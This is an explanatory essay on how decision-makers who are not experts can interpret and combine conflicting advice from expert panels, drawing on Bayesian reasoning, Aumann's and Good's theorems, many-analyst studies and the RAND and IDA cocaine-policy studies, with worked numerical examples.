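# Combining conflicting expert panels' advice for decision-makers who are not experts

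## What expert panels give a decision-maker, and why panels conflict

An expert panel is a group of specialists whose judgments are combined into one piece of advice for a decision-maker, through a report, a survey or a vote. The decision-maker, who may be a minister, a hospital board or a company director, must choose an action but cannot check the specialists' reasoning directly. Panels exist because decision-makers lack the specialists' knowledge. When two panels answer the same question differently, that lack of knowledge also makes it hard for the decision-maker to tell which panel is wrong, or whether either is.

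In a hypothetical case, a decision-maker faces a possible loss of 100 units, in money or whatever else she counts. A precaution that would use up 8 units would prevent the loss. Panel A estimates the chance of the loss at 2%, and Panel B at 20%.

A probability here is a degree of confidence. Panel A's members expect the harm in about two of every hundred situations they consider similar to this one. To use this probability, the decision-maker multiplies it by the cost of the harm, which gives the expected cost of going without the precaution.

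| | If Panel A is right (2%) | If Panel B is right (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution | 8 | 8 |
| Go without it | 2 | 20 |

The precaution is worth buying if the chance of harm exceeds 8%. Panel A puts the chance below that and Panel B puts it above. On average, she wastes 6 units if she buys the precaution and Panel A is right, and loses 12 if she goes without it and Panel B is right. She could pool the two estimates, which means combining them into one probability by a formula. A simple average gives 11%, but it doesn't explain why the panels disagree.

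### What goes into an opinion

An opinion is an expert's stated conclusion, which rests on both data and background assumptions. A background assumption is a premise the expert relies on and the data do not settle, such as a model, a definition or a starting probability. The economist Charles Manski summarizes the logic of all research as assumptions plus data yielding conclusions. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, adds that with the data held fixed, stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions.

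The starting probability, called the prior, is what someone believes before seeing the evidence in question. Two panels with different priors can interpret the same evidence in the same way and still reach different conclusions. Suppose both panels see the same warning sign and agree that it is twice as likely to appear when the harm is coming as when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then has each panel double its odds. Panel A goes from odds of 1 to 98, about a 1% chance, to 1 to 49, which is 2%. Panel B goes from 1 to 8, about 11%, to 1 to 4, which is 20%. A decision-maker who sees only "2%" and "20%" cannot tell that the whole disagreement comes from the priors.

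### Where the gap can come from

Apart from their priors, the panels may have different evidence. Panel B may have seen an incident report, for example, that Panel A never saw. Panel B's odds are about twelve times Panel A's, so to move someone from Panel A's position to Panel B's, the report would have to be strong evidence, about twelve times as likely if the harm is coming as if it is not. This kind of conflict is the easiest to resolve, because the panels can share their evidence.

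Sharing evidence does not resolve a disagreement between panels that use different models. For example, two panels might have the same record of fifty past cases, one of which ended in the harm. Panel A treats all fifty as comparable with the present case and estimates the risk at one in fifty, or 2%. Panel B thinks only five are comparable, including the one that ended in the harm, and estimates the risk at one in five, or 20%. The record does not show which cases are comparable. Manski calls an assumption like this nonrefutable when it and its alternatives all fit the available data, and he observes that disagreements over such assumptions are especially likely to persist.

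Panels may also appear to conflict because they define the question differently. A 2% chance of harm each year comes to about a 20% chance of harm at some point in eleven years. If Panel A says 2% for the next year and Panel B says 20% for the next eleven, they agree, and the decision-maker needs to work out which period her precaution covers.

When a panel gives a recommendation instead of a number, its advice depends partly on its values. Suppose two panels both estimate a 5% chance of harm. Panel A values the harm at 100 units, calculates an expected loss of 5, and advises against spending 8 to prevent it. Panel B includes some suffering that Panel A left out, values the harm at 200, calculates an expected loss of 10, and advises spending the 8. The panels disagree only about how much the harm matters, which is arguably for the decision-maker to judge, not them.

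Real conflicts will usually blend several of these. The trouble is that they look alike from outside and call for quite different responses.

### Must honest experts end up agreeing?

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. This well-known theorem comes close to the idea that competent people who talk for long enough should converge. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because both people must know the two probabilities, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

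Aumann's theorem rests on the idea that an opinion is itself evidence. Suppose Panel A estimates a risk at 2% and Panel B at 20%, and each is sure that the other started from the same beliefs. On hearing "20%", Panel A has to infer that Panel B has seen something alarming, so it raises its estimate. Panel B hears "2%" and lowers its own for a similar reason. Each revision can give the other panel new information. The theorem applies once the panels have nothing more to learn from each other's estimates, at which point the two estimates must be equal.

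Two panels that still differ after years of argument do not necessarily have different priors. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof needs but the usual statement of the theorem omits. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each revises beliefs by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that each revises only on true information. Lederman then builds examples in which one of these assumptions is weakened in a fairly natural way, and two people with the same prior who fully know each other's probabilities still keep different ones. Both people in these examples revise correctly from the shared prior, but they lack common knowledge of some part of this. For two panels with the same prior to keep disagreeing, it can be enough that Panel A is unsure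 whether Panel B started from that prior.

Lasting disagreement therefore implies that at least one of the many conditions for agreement fails. The panels may have different priors, which is often a plausible explanation. They may never have properly exchanged opinions, as is normal when two bodies publish separate reports a year apart. Or somebody may be reasoning badly. The decision-maker cannot tell which explanation applies from the disagreement alone, and disagreement does not prove bad faith. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two panels with the same foolish prior would also agree under Aumann's conditions.

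### The same data, different answers

The fifty-case example above is hypothetical. To test whether assumptions alone divide real experts, researchers have given many teams the same data set and question.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, recruited 61 analysts in 29 teams to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams used the same data, which covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The paper reports each team's result as an odds ratio, converted where a team had used another measure. This ratio is the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned, so 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and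 nine found no significant effect in either direction.

The full range somewhat overstates the conflict. The two highest estimates were very imprecise (for the highest, 2.93, the 95% interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66), and without them the top figure is 1.71. The split between twenty and nine is harder to dismiss. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, which are factors, such as a player's position or height, that an analyst allows for before comparing groups. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs about referees, and their ratings of one another's methods did not readily explain the differences. The teams had also commented on each other's approaches halfway through, which should have brought them closer together.

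Some of the spread probably arises because the question is ambiguous. "More likely to get a red card" could mean the overall difference between two groups of players, or the difference that remains among players in the same position with similar habits on the field. A team that adds or drops a control variable is partly choosing which of these questions to answer. In practice, disagreements over models are hard to separate from disagreements over definitions, even for the analysts.

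A larger experiment looked for the choices responsible. Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, gave 73 teams, 161 researchers in all, the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They promised every researcher who finished a place among the paper's authors whatever the result, so nobody had a reason to chase an exciting one. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew two conclusions, one for each measure of immigration, which made 89 in total: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 held that these data could not test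 it. (A "rejection" could mean only that a team found nothing clear, so the 54 and the 23 contradict each other less flatly than the words suggest.)

Breznau and colleagues then coded the teams' decisions and used 107 of them to try to predict the results. About 95% of the variation in the numerical estimates remained unexplained. This may be the most uncomfortable finding for a decision-maker, because even an outsider with the full record of the teams' work could not easily tell which choice made the results differ.

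Whether the researchers' politics played a part is in dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined the same experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. The working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reported that pro-immigration teams found more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams found more negative ones. A comment on the published article, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduces their numbers but traces the association to a coding error. Until this dispute is settled, it seems safer not to rely on ideology as the explanation.

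The organisers of both experiments may have picked unusually messy questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample, with one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data for each claim, producing 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same effect size as the original within a narrow margin, but analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of cases. They found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. For about a third of the claims, every analyst agreed with the original. Analysts reached the original conclusion more often for claims from experiments than for claims from observational data, where the analyst has more to decide.

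Competent analysts of the same data set seem to contradict each other outright only rarely, at least in the social and behavioural sciences, but they commonly split between "there is an effect" and "we cannot tell". That split is enough to matter to someone with a threshold at 8%. Real panels have more room to diverge than these teams did, because they rarely have the same data or the same wording of the question.

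### Why the assumptions go unstated

If Panel B had written "20%, counting only the five cases that we regard as comparable", the decision-maker would at least know what to ask. Experts often leave such clauses out, and the simplest reason is habit. Breznau and colleagues write that many analytical choices are so small that they "do not even register as decisions"; researchers take them for standard procedure. Silberzahn and colleagues note that analysts sometimes use a method because they know it, and that peer reviewers often don't question the choice. A panel whose members all trained in one field may have no one who notices its assumptions.

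Manski's explanation is that experts are tempted to assume more than they can defend because the scientific community rewards strong new findings and the public wants clear recommendations. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, about an economist who offered President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range of values. Johnson supposedly replied that "ranges are for cattle" and asked for a single number.

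Manski's main example is a letter from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. In March 2010 the office told the Speaker of the House that the pending health care bill would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019, and it gave no margin of error. For the following decade, it gave only a "broad range" of between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. Manski points out that doctors and insurers could change their behaviour soon after the law passed, so it makes little sense for the uncertainty to begin in year eleven. The office's director probably knew this, but the ten-year figure has a formal role in the budget process, and custom required a single number. When rival analysts are under the same pressure but start from different assumptions, they produce conflicting exact figures, which Manski calls "dueling certitudes".

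Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, finds little evidence that clients cannot cope with uncertainty, though people who defend overstating certainty tend to give this as the reason. Some people dislike some kinds of uncertainty, but people vary a great deal. He also notes that climate researchers often go to considerable lengths to quantify what they do not know, which suggests that this practice can change.

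*Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) offers a model in which even an expert who cares only about giving good advice may not state the conditions on it. An action is equally likely to be good or bad. The expert can say "take it" or "take it if you observe X". X helps predict whether the action is good if he is competent and is worthless if he is not, but he does not know which he is. The simple advice is right half the time whether or not he is competent, so its outcome reveals nothing about him. The conditional advice is right more often on average, but its outcome is evidence of his competence.

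In one setting that Davies works through, the expert has a 25% chance of being competent, and a competent expert's condition gives the right answer 90% of the time. Conditional advice is then right 60% of the time overall, clearly better than 50%. If the advice turns out right, the client's confidence in the expert rises from 25% to 37.5%. If it turns out wrong, her confidence falls to about 6%. Her confidence stays the same on average, so the expert would state the condition if his payoff rises in a straight line with his reputation, or if he gains more from a rise in reputation than he loses from a fall. But he may drop the condition if reputation has diminishing returns, so that the fall hurts more than the rise helps. Using a square-root curve for these diminishing returns, Davies finds that the expert drops the condition once a perfect reputation is worth more to him than about three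 times the value of getting this one decision right. It is easy to imagine reputation mattering that much when years of future work are at stake.

This doesn't quite fit Manski's account. Manski's analysts leave out their assumptions to sound sure, whereas Davies's expert leaves out the condition because stating it would commit him to something that events could prove wrong. Both motives could operate in the same committee, and either way the decision-maker receives an answer without the assumptions or conditions it depends on. Davies's argument is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it assumes a client who can judge how useful a condition might be once she hears it but could never have thought of it herself. Real clients may be unable to judge a technical condition, and may think of an obvious one themselves. Where an expert keeps his post only if his perceived competence stays above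 some bar, Davies shows that the client can get him to state the condition by setting the bar so low that he is sure to keep the post, or so high that he is sure to lose it. In either case, stating the condition can't affect whether he keeps the post.

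## When conflicting advice is worth less than no advice

A well-known theorem suggests that a decision-maker who receives two contradictory reports is no worse off for having asked, though she may feel otherwise. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information, correctly interpreted, cannot lower a person's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931.

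The value of advice is how much better the decision-maker can expect to do with the advice than by acting on what she already believes. By Good's theorem this value can be zero but never negative. Without the advice, she has to choose one action for every situation she might be in. With it, she can choose a separate action for each message the panel might send. She can still choose the same action for every message, so her best plan with the advice is at least as good on average as her best plan without it. In symbols, with m for the message, a for the action and EU for expected utility:

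Σ P(m) · max EU(a | m) ≥ max Σ P(m) · EU(a | m)

Both sums are over the messages, and each maximum is over the actions. The left side is what she expects if she hears the message before deciding, and the right side is what she expects if she decides now.

Suppose again that she faces a possible loss of 100, can prevent it for 8, and estimates the chance of harm at 5%. Without more information, she skips the precaution and expects to lose 5. Now she gets a free test that gives an alarm 80% of the time when harm is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. An alarm would raise her probability of harm to about 17%, and she would buy the precaution. No alarm would lower it to about 1.3%, and she would skip it. Her expected cost falls from 5 to 2.84, so the test is worth 2.16 to her. If the test were so weak that even an alarm left her probability below 8%, she would skip the precaution either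 way and the test would be worth nothing.

David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever the decision, if and only if the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. Two panels' reports together are therefore at least as useful as either alone, even if they contradict each other, because a reader of both can disregard one.

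Good's theorem applies only to a single decision-maker who maximises expected utility and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Getting the information must involve no expense, delay or distress, and asking for it must not change the events she is worried about. (A regulator who convenes a panel on whether a bank is solvent may start the run she fears.) Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and goes through what the proof presupposes. If conflicting advice leaves someone worse off, one of these conditions has failed, and it should be possible to identify which.

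The most common failure is probably misinterpretation. A panel that answers "20%" to every question about risk provides no information, so a decision-maker who starts with an estimate of 5% should keep it. If she adopts the panel's 20% and the possible loss is 100, she would spend 8 to avoid an expected loss of 5, because she believes the expected loss is 20. This is a face-value reading, which means treating an expert's opinion as one's own best estimate without allowing for the assumptions in it.

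### Well-informed experts and well-understood experts

Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, give a model of opinions that mix evidence with assumptions. An expert wants to estimate some quantity θ. Before seeing any evidence, she believes that θ is normally distributed around a mean μ with variance 1. This prior mean μ, which Sethi and Yildiz call her perspective, is her background assumption in the form of a number. She then sees a signal x, which equals θ plus a random error with variance 1/π. The precision π measures how well informed she is. Bayes' rule gives her opinion:

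y = (μ + πx) / (1 + π)

With π = 1, the opinion is half assumption and half evidence. With π = 4, the evidence makes up four fifths of it.

The reader sees only y. She knows π but is unsure about μ, and the precision of her knowledge of μ is v. To get at the evidence, she can multiply y by (1 + π)/π, which gives θ, plus the expert's random error, plus μ/π. Her best guess about μ removes part of the last term. The noise that remains has variance

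1/π + 1/(π²v)

A reader learns less from an expert when the expert's evidence is limited or when she doesn't know the expert's assumptions. She may therefore learn more from a less well-informed expert whom she understands better. Sethi and Yildiz suggest that in a promotion case, a senior generalist with a long record of reviews may be more useful than a young specialist whose strong views nobody else knows. They also suggest that an election pollster's known biases may do less harm than another pollster's unknown ones.

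The promotion case originally had no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. If the generalist's evidence has a precision of 1.5 and the reader knows his assumption well (v = 10), the noise in his opinion is 0.67 + 0.04 = 0.71. If the specialist's evidence is much better, with a precision of 4, but the reader knows almost nothing about her assumption (v = 0.1), the noise in her opinion is 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875. It would be only 0.25 if the reader knew her assumption exactly.

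A reader also learns something about an expert from each opinion the expert gives. Sethi and Yildiz derive how much she learns, which depends on what she already knows about the question. With the numbers above, if she has almost no evidence of her own, hearing one opinion from the specialist would raise v for the specialist from 0.1 to 0.15. This would lower the noise in the specialist's next opinion to 0.67, slightly below the generalist's. A reader as well informed as the specialist would learn nearly three times as much about the specialist's assumption from the same opinion. The non-expert therefore starts with less evidence and is also slower to work out what experts are assuming.

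She may also never hear that first opinion. In the model, each person consults whoever is most informative today, which tends to favour people they have consulted before. Sethi and Yildiz show that if people start out knowing little enough about one another's perspectives, each is likely to end up permanently consulting only a small set of familiar experts, even when someone outside the set is better informed. A ministry that always goes back to the same advisory committee may be choosing sensibly each time and still miss better advice over the years.

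In this model, listening harms no one because every reader knows how noisy each opinion is. As v approaches zero, the value of the opinion approaches zero but never becomes negative. Listening can harm only a reader who adjusts incorrectly for μ.

### The cost of a face-value reading

The loss figures below are calculated from Sethi and Yildiz's formula for an opinion but do not appear in their paper. Suppose a hospital board must plan how many beds to provide next winter. Let θ be next winter's demand for beds minus average winter demand, in hundreds of beds. The board knows that, over many winters, θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its loss is the square of its error, so it loses by providing too many beds as well as too few. If it asks nobody and plans for average demand, its expected loss is 1.

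The experts all have a precision of 1, so each expert's opinion is the simple average of her starting assumption and her signal. Their prior means vary around 0 with variance s² = 4, so an expert typically starts from an assumption about 200 beds too high or too low. Suppose the coming winter will be normal and an expert's data correctly show this, but she started from an assumption of 200 extra beds. Her opinion is then 100 extra beds, and a board that adopts it pays for 100 beds it doesn't need.

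| What the board does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Asks nobody | 1.00 |
| Takes one opinion at face value | 1.50 |
| Takes the plain average of two opinions with independent assumptions | 0.875 |
| Takes the plain average of two opinions with a shared assumption | 1.375 |
| Reads one opinion with allowance for the unknown assumption | 0.83 |
| Reads one opinion with the assumption disclosed | 0.50 |

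If the board takes one opinion at face value, its error is half of (μ + random error − θ). The three terms have variances 4, 1 and 1, so the expected loss is 6/4, or 1.50. The board does worse than if it had asked nobody, even though the expert is honest and competent and has real evidence.

Averaging two experts' opinions helps if their assumptions are independent, because an assumption that is too high will often offset one that is too low. It helps much less if the experts share an assumption, because their errors then go in the same direction. Even the average of a hundred opinions that rest on one shared assumption has an expected loss of 1.25, which is worse than asking nobody.

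A board that knows how widely experts' assumptions vary can give an expert's estimate less weight. In this example, it should move only a third of the way from its own estimate to the expert's, which lowers the expected loss to 0.83. If the expert discloses her assumption, the board can subtract it and recover her evidence, and the loss falls to 0.50. To do as well by adopting the plain average of experts' estimates without adjustment, the board would need five experts with independent assumptions.

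The allowance can be hard to make because it depends on s², which a non-expert may have no way to judge. If the board thinks that s² is 1 when it is really 4, it moves two thirds of the way to the expert's opinion, and its expected loss is 1.00, the same as if it had not asked. If the board is sure that the expert started from the board's own prior, it moves all the way. Taking the opinion at face value is then the correct response to a false belief about the expert, which may be why it comes so naturally.

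For any precision π, the expected loss from one opinion at face value is (s² + 1 + π) / (1 + π)². This is greater than 1, the loss from asking nobody, when

s² > π(1 + π)

With π = 1 the threshold is 2, so a face-value reading does harm once experts' assumptions typically miss by more than about 140 beds. With π = 4 the threshold is 20, and they would have to miss by more than about 450. When experts have good data, a face-value reading is therefore unlikely to be worse than no advice. The risk of harm is greatest when the evidence is thin and experts start from very different assumptions, and those are often the questions on which panels conflict.

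The example also favors the board's own judgment by assuming that its prior is exactly right. Suppose instead that the true average is 100 beds above what the board considers normal. Asking nobody then has an expected loss of 2.00. Taking the expert's advice at face value has a lower expected loss, 1.50 if the experts' assumptions are scattered around the true average and 1.75 if they are scattered around the board's mistaken one. Whether advice is worse than no advice always depends on how good the decision-maker's judgment would have been without it.

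### Choosing the panel that suits

A decision-maker whose panels conflict can also go wrong by using only the one she likes. In the earlier example, the loss is 100 and the precaution costs 8. Suppose she starts at a 20% chance of harm and consults two panels that each answer "safe" or "dangerous". Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Without advice, she would buy the precaution.

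If she interprets the answers correctly, she skips the precaution only when both panels say "safe", and her expected cost is 6.52. If she skips it whenever at least one panel says "safe", because she would rather not spend the money, her expected cost is 11.56, considerably more than if she had asked nobody. After learning that at least one of the two panels says "safe", she should still put the chance of harm at about 12%, which is above her threshold. A single panel could not have misled her in this way, because she should still have bought the precaution after one "safe" (the chance of harm would be 9.7%), and she would have had no second panel to turn to for the answer she wanted.

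This failure occurs only when panels conflict, and consulting more panels makes it worse, because it becomes more likely that one of them will give the decision-maker the answer she wants. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that she takes account of everything she has heard.

### When several people decide

A lone decision-maker can ignore a report they distrust, but members of a group often can't, because each has to consider how the others will use it. Suppose two regions each hold 100 units, and a flood will destroy 84 units in one of them, with each equally likely to be hit. If they agree beforehand to split the loss, each ends up with 58. But if a panel correctly forecasts which region the flood will hit before they sign, the safe region refuses the agreement, leaving one region with 100 and the other with 16. If utility is the square root of units held, to reflect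 diminishing returns, each region's expected utility falls from 7.6 to 7.0. Both regions would therefore have voted beforehand not to commission the forecast, even though it is free, accurate and correctly interpreted.

Manski points out that the US Congress, whose members have different beliefs and aims, would not necessarily make better decisions if the Congressional Budget Office stated the uncertainty in its estimates. He adds that nothing in game theory shows that the current practice is better either, and he leaves open whether the theory can give useful guidance here.

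Conflicting advice may also prevent people from coordinating. If two agencies need compatible equipment but follow different panels, both might have done better with a single panel, even a mediocre one. Manski considers a similar argument, that accepted official figures keep people from dealing with uncertainty in incompatible ways. He thinks such arguments justify overstated certainty in limited contexts at most.

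### Advice that widens uncertainty

Some decision-makers feel able to say only that a chance lies somewhere in a range, such as 10% to 90%. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that, for people with such imprecise probabilities, Good's theorem does not hold in general under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

One reason is dilation, an effect in which new information widens a range of probabilities whatever the information turns out to be. Suppose a decision-maker is confident that the chance of harm is exactly 50%. She asks a panel whether harm will occur, knowing only that the panel is right between 10% and 90% of the time. If it says "yes", the chance of harm equals the panel's chance of being right, which is somewhere from 10% to 90%. If it says "no", the chance of harm equals the panel's chance of being wrong, which gives the same range. Either answer leaves her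 with a much less precise estimate than she had before.

This can leave her worse off if she judges actions by their worst case. Suppose the harm would cost her 100 units and the precaution costs 60. Before hearing the panel, she expects to lose 50 without the precaution, so she doesn't buy it. After either answer, her worst case is a 90% chance of harm, with an expected loss of 90, so she buys the precaution. She can foresee this, and by her present judgment it makes her 10 units worse off, so she would pay not to hear the panel.

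*Can free evidence be bad?* makes explicit that the result depends on how she handles a sequence of choices. She would lose nothing by listening if she could bind herself in advance to ignore the panel, or if she had a single probability for its reliability. One could reasonably treat the example as an objection to worst-case reasoning and not to the advice. Still, a decision-maker who cannot judge an expert's reliability at all is in much the position the example describes, and it seems understandable that she might come away from a panel knowing less than she thought she did.

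### Two studies of cocaine control

Manski's "dueling certitudes" include two forecasts for the health care bill. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cut deficits by $138 billion, while Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, said it would raise them by $562 billion. He replaced the office's assumptions with his own, without accusing it of faulty reasoning, and his figure was just as exact.

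A better-documented case comes from US drug policy in the 1990s. *Controlling Cocaine* (Rydell and Everingham, 1994), a study by the research institute RAND, estimated how much extra spending each of four approaches would need to reduce cocaine consumption by about 3 metric tons over 15 years, equal to 1% of one year's consumption. The estimates were $783 million for control in the source countries, $366 million for interdiction (seizing drugs on their way to the United States), $246 million for domestic enforcement, and $34 million for treatment of heavy users.

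In the calculation for enforcement, consumption falls because the price rises. An extra $246 million of enforcement would cost dealers about $750 million, which is 2% of what users spent on cocaine in a year. Dealers would pass this on, raising prices by 2%. Rydell and Everingham assumed that each 1% rise in price cuts consumption by 0.5%, which gives the 1% reduction. The calculation for treatment is more direct. At $1,740 each, $34 million pays for about 19,500 treatments. Consumption falls by 0.6 tons while people are in treatment and by another 2.4 tons afterwards, because an estimated 13% of those treated do not go back to heavy use.

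Crane, Rivolo and Comfort (1997), at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), estimated that cutting cocaine consumption by 1% through interdiction would cost $30–60 million, roughly a tenth of RAND's estimate for interdiction and close to its estimate for treatment. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999) sets out their reasoning. Cocaine prices had fallen steeply from 1983 to 1989 and then levelled off. The IDA analysts fitted an exponential curve to the fall and extended it past 1989. The actual price was about $55 a gram, against about $35 on the curve, and they attributed the whole gap to interdiction. On this reading, interdiction had raised prices by about 60% and cut consumption by about 30%, for $1–2 billion a year.

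Both studies reached Congress. Lee Brown, who directed the White House drug policy office, cited the RAND study in a 1995 statement as compelling evidence for treatment. In 1996 William Zeliff, who chaired a House subcommittee, held a hearing on the IDA study and used it to criticise the administration's reliance on treatment and on the RAND findings. As the National Research Council notes, neither study had appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. (The RAND team did publish a journal version of its model, Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham (1996), in *Enforcement or Treatment?*)

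The drug policy office then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to assess both studies. The council's committee, chaired by Manski, examined each study separately and concluded that neither study's findings were credible enough to influence national policy. It did not try to reconcile the studies or offer its own estimate of which policy was cheaper.

The National Research Council called the RAND study a coherent way to think about the problem and a good starting point for better models. But it found many unsubstantiated assumptions about how people produce, distribute and use cocaine, and held that plausible changes to them could reverse the main conclusions. It was harsher on the IDA study. It valued the data on prices and use but found no reason to believe that prices would have kept to an exponential path. The change in 1989 might have come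 from the Colombian authorities' destruction of the Medellín cartel. The IDA analysts had also matched smaller price rises to eight "major" interdiction events, but even after a classified briefing the committee did not know how they had chosen the eight, or whether they had done so before or after seeing the prices. One event was Peru's policy of shooting down smugglers' aircraft in 1995, but shipments on that route had already been falling for over two years.

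The RAND team disputed the verdict in *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study*. Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000) argue there that most of the criticisms either rest on an incomplete understanding of the model or make no important difference to the results. They accept two as potentially valid: that the data on treatment are too weak, and that price rises pass down the supply chain differently from how the model assumes. They also argue that a model can help with a decision even if it is not almost certain to be right. Rydell and Everingham had disclosed some of the model's sensitivities in the original study. They reported that the effect of price on consumption would have to be seven times their assumed level before enforcement beat treatment, and that treatment would still beat enforcement if its benefits ended on the day the patient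 left.

The concession about prices may matter a lot. In the RAND calculation, an extra dollar of cost to dealers adds a dollar to the retail price. The IDA analysts believed that wholesale and retail prices rise and fall in proportion. Retail cocaine cost nearly four times as much per gram as wholesale, so a one-dollar rise at wholesale would add almost four dollars at retail. This assumption could explain part of the gap between the two estimates, although the committee doubted the evidence for it.

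### Worse than nothing, or merely worthless?

The committee's verdict, if correct, shows that the two studies had little or no value as guides to policy. A reader who knew this would have ignored them and lost nothing. The studies were worse than no advice only if somebody took one at face value, acted differently because of it, and got a worse result. The National Research Council and Manski document how politicians used the studies in argument, but they do not identify a budget decision that either study changed. Brown and Zeliff each cited the study that supported the policy he favoured, and each might have argued for the same policy without it. The committee also did not decide who was right. If treatment really was the cheaper policy, taking the RAND study at face value would have done some good.

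Manski suggests two less direct harms. Overstated conclusions damage public trust in science, and policymakers who believe a question is settled will not see the value of further research. Both are plausible, but he argues for them without measuring them.

The conflict itself may also have been useful. Officials at the US Department of Health and Human Services made this point in 2010, when their estimates for the health care bill differed from other agencies'. They wrote that such differences may confuse policymakers but are "a useful reminder that all such estimates are uncertain", and that the true figure could lie outside the whole range. The cocaine studies fit this account fairly well, because a single study might have escaped the scrutiny these two received. The National Research Council reports that people were more sceptical of each study because the two contradicted each other,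 and the drug policy office, which had helped to pay for the RAND study, asked for an outside assessment.

The hospital example shows how strong such a warning can be. Suppose the board does not know whether experts all start from the same correct assumption (s² = 0) or from widely scattered ones (s² = 4). Two experts then differ by 200 beds. A gap of exactly that size is about eleven times as likely if their assumptions are scattered. If the board had thought the two possibilities equally likely, it should now be fairly sure that taking the experts' opinions at face value is unsafe.

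A reader has to see both opinions to benefit from this warning. Manski recounts that dozens of studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns affect crime. Some found that the laws reduced every category of violent crime by 5 to 8 percent, and others found no effect or an increase. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2005 that the evidence could not settle the question. A legislator who had read only the studies that found a reduction would have had no reason to suspect that the evidence was inconclusive.

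Disagreement also gives no warning of a mistaken assumption that the panels share, because a shared mistake does not drive their opinions apart. In the cocaine case, the RAND and IDA analysts disagreed by a factor of about ten on the cost of interdiction, but both assumed that a 1% rise in price cuts consumption by 0.5%. If the true figure were 1%, both cost estimates would roughly halve and would still differ by a factor of about ten.

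## Judging rival experts without their expertise

A legislator who had read both cocaine studies would still have had to decide which to believe, if either. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to set them against an expert's. Two people who claim expertise give her incompatible answers, and she has no time to become an expert herself. The question is whether she can have a good reason to trust one more than the other.

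The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons to think the expert has good ones. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the arguments they offer, agreement from further experts, appraisals of them by other experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

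Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that all five are relevant and that people use them. But he thinks they don't help a novice who is at a loss, because applying any of them properly takes expertise.

### Arguments and credentials

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, whose truth the novice cannot judge, and exoteric ones, whose truth she can. Most premises of a technical argument are esoteric, and she cannot judge how well they support the conclusion either, so following the argument can rarely give her a reason to accept it. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Speed and fluency are weaker evidence, since coaching can produce both.

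Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled at debate. A written exchange probably removes part of the debaters' advantage. A reader who knows nothing about drug markets can see from the RAND team's response to the National Research Council which two criticisms the team conceded, but she can't tell whether it was right to reject the others.

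Debates are even less informative when assumptions go unstated, because experts mostly attack what their opponents have said. The RAND and IDA analysts made the same assumption about how price affects consumption, so neither side would have had a reason to raise it in a debate.

Credentials are easier to check. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and believe the propositions that the examiners consider fundamental. A credential therefore helps screen out people who know nothing about the subject, but it is also evidence that the holder shares the field's background assumptions. Panels from two rival disciplines can both have excellent credentials and still start from different assumptions.

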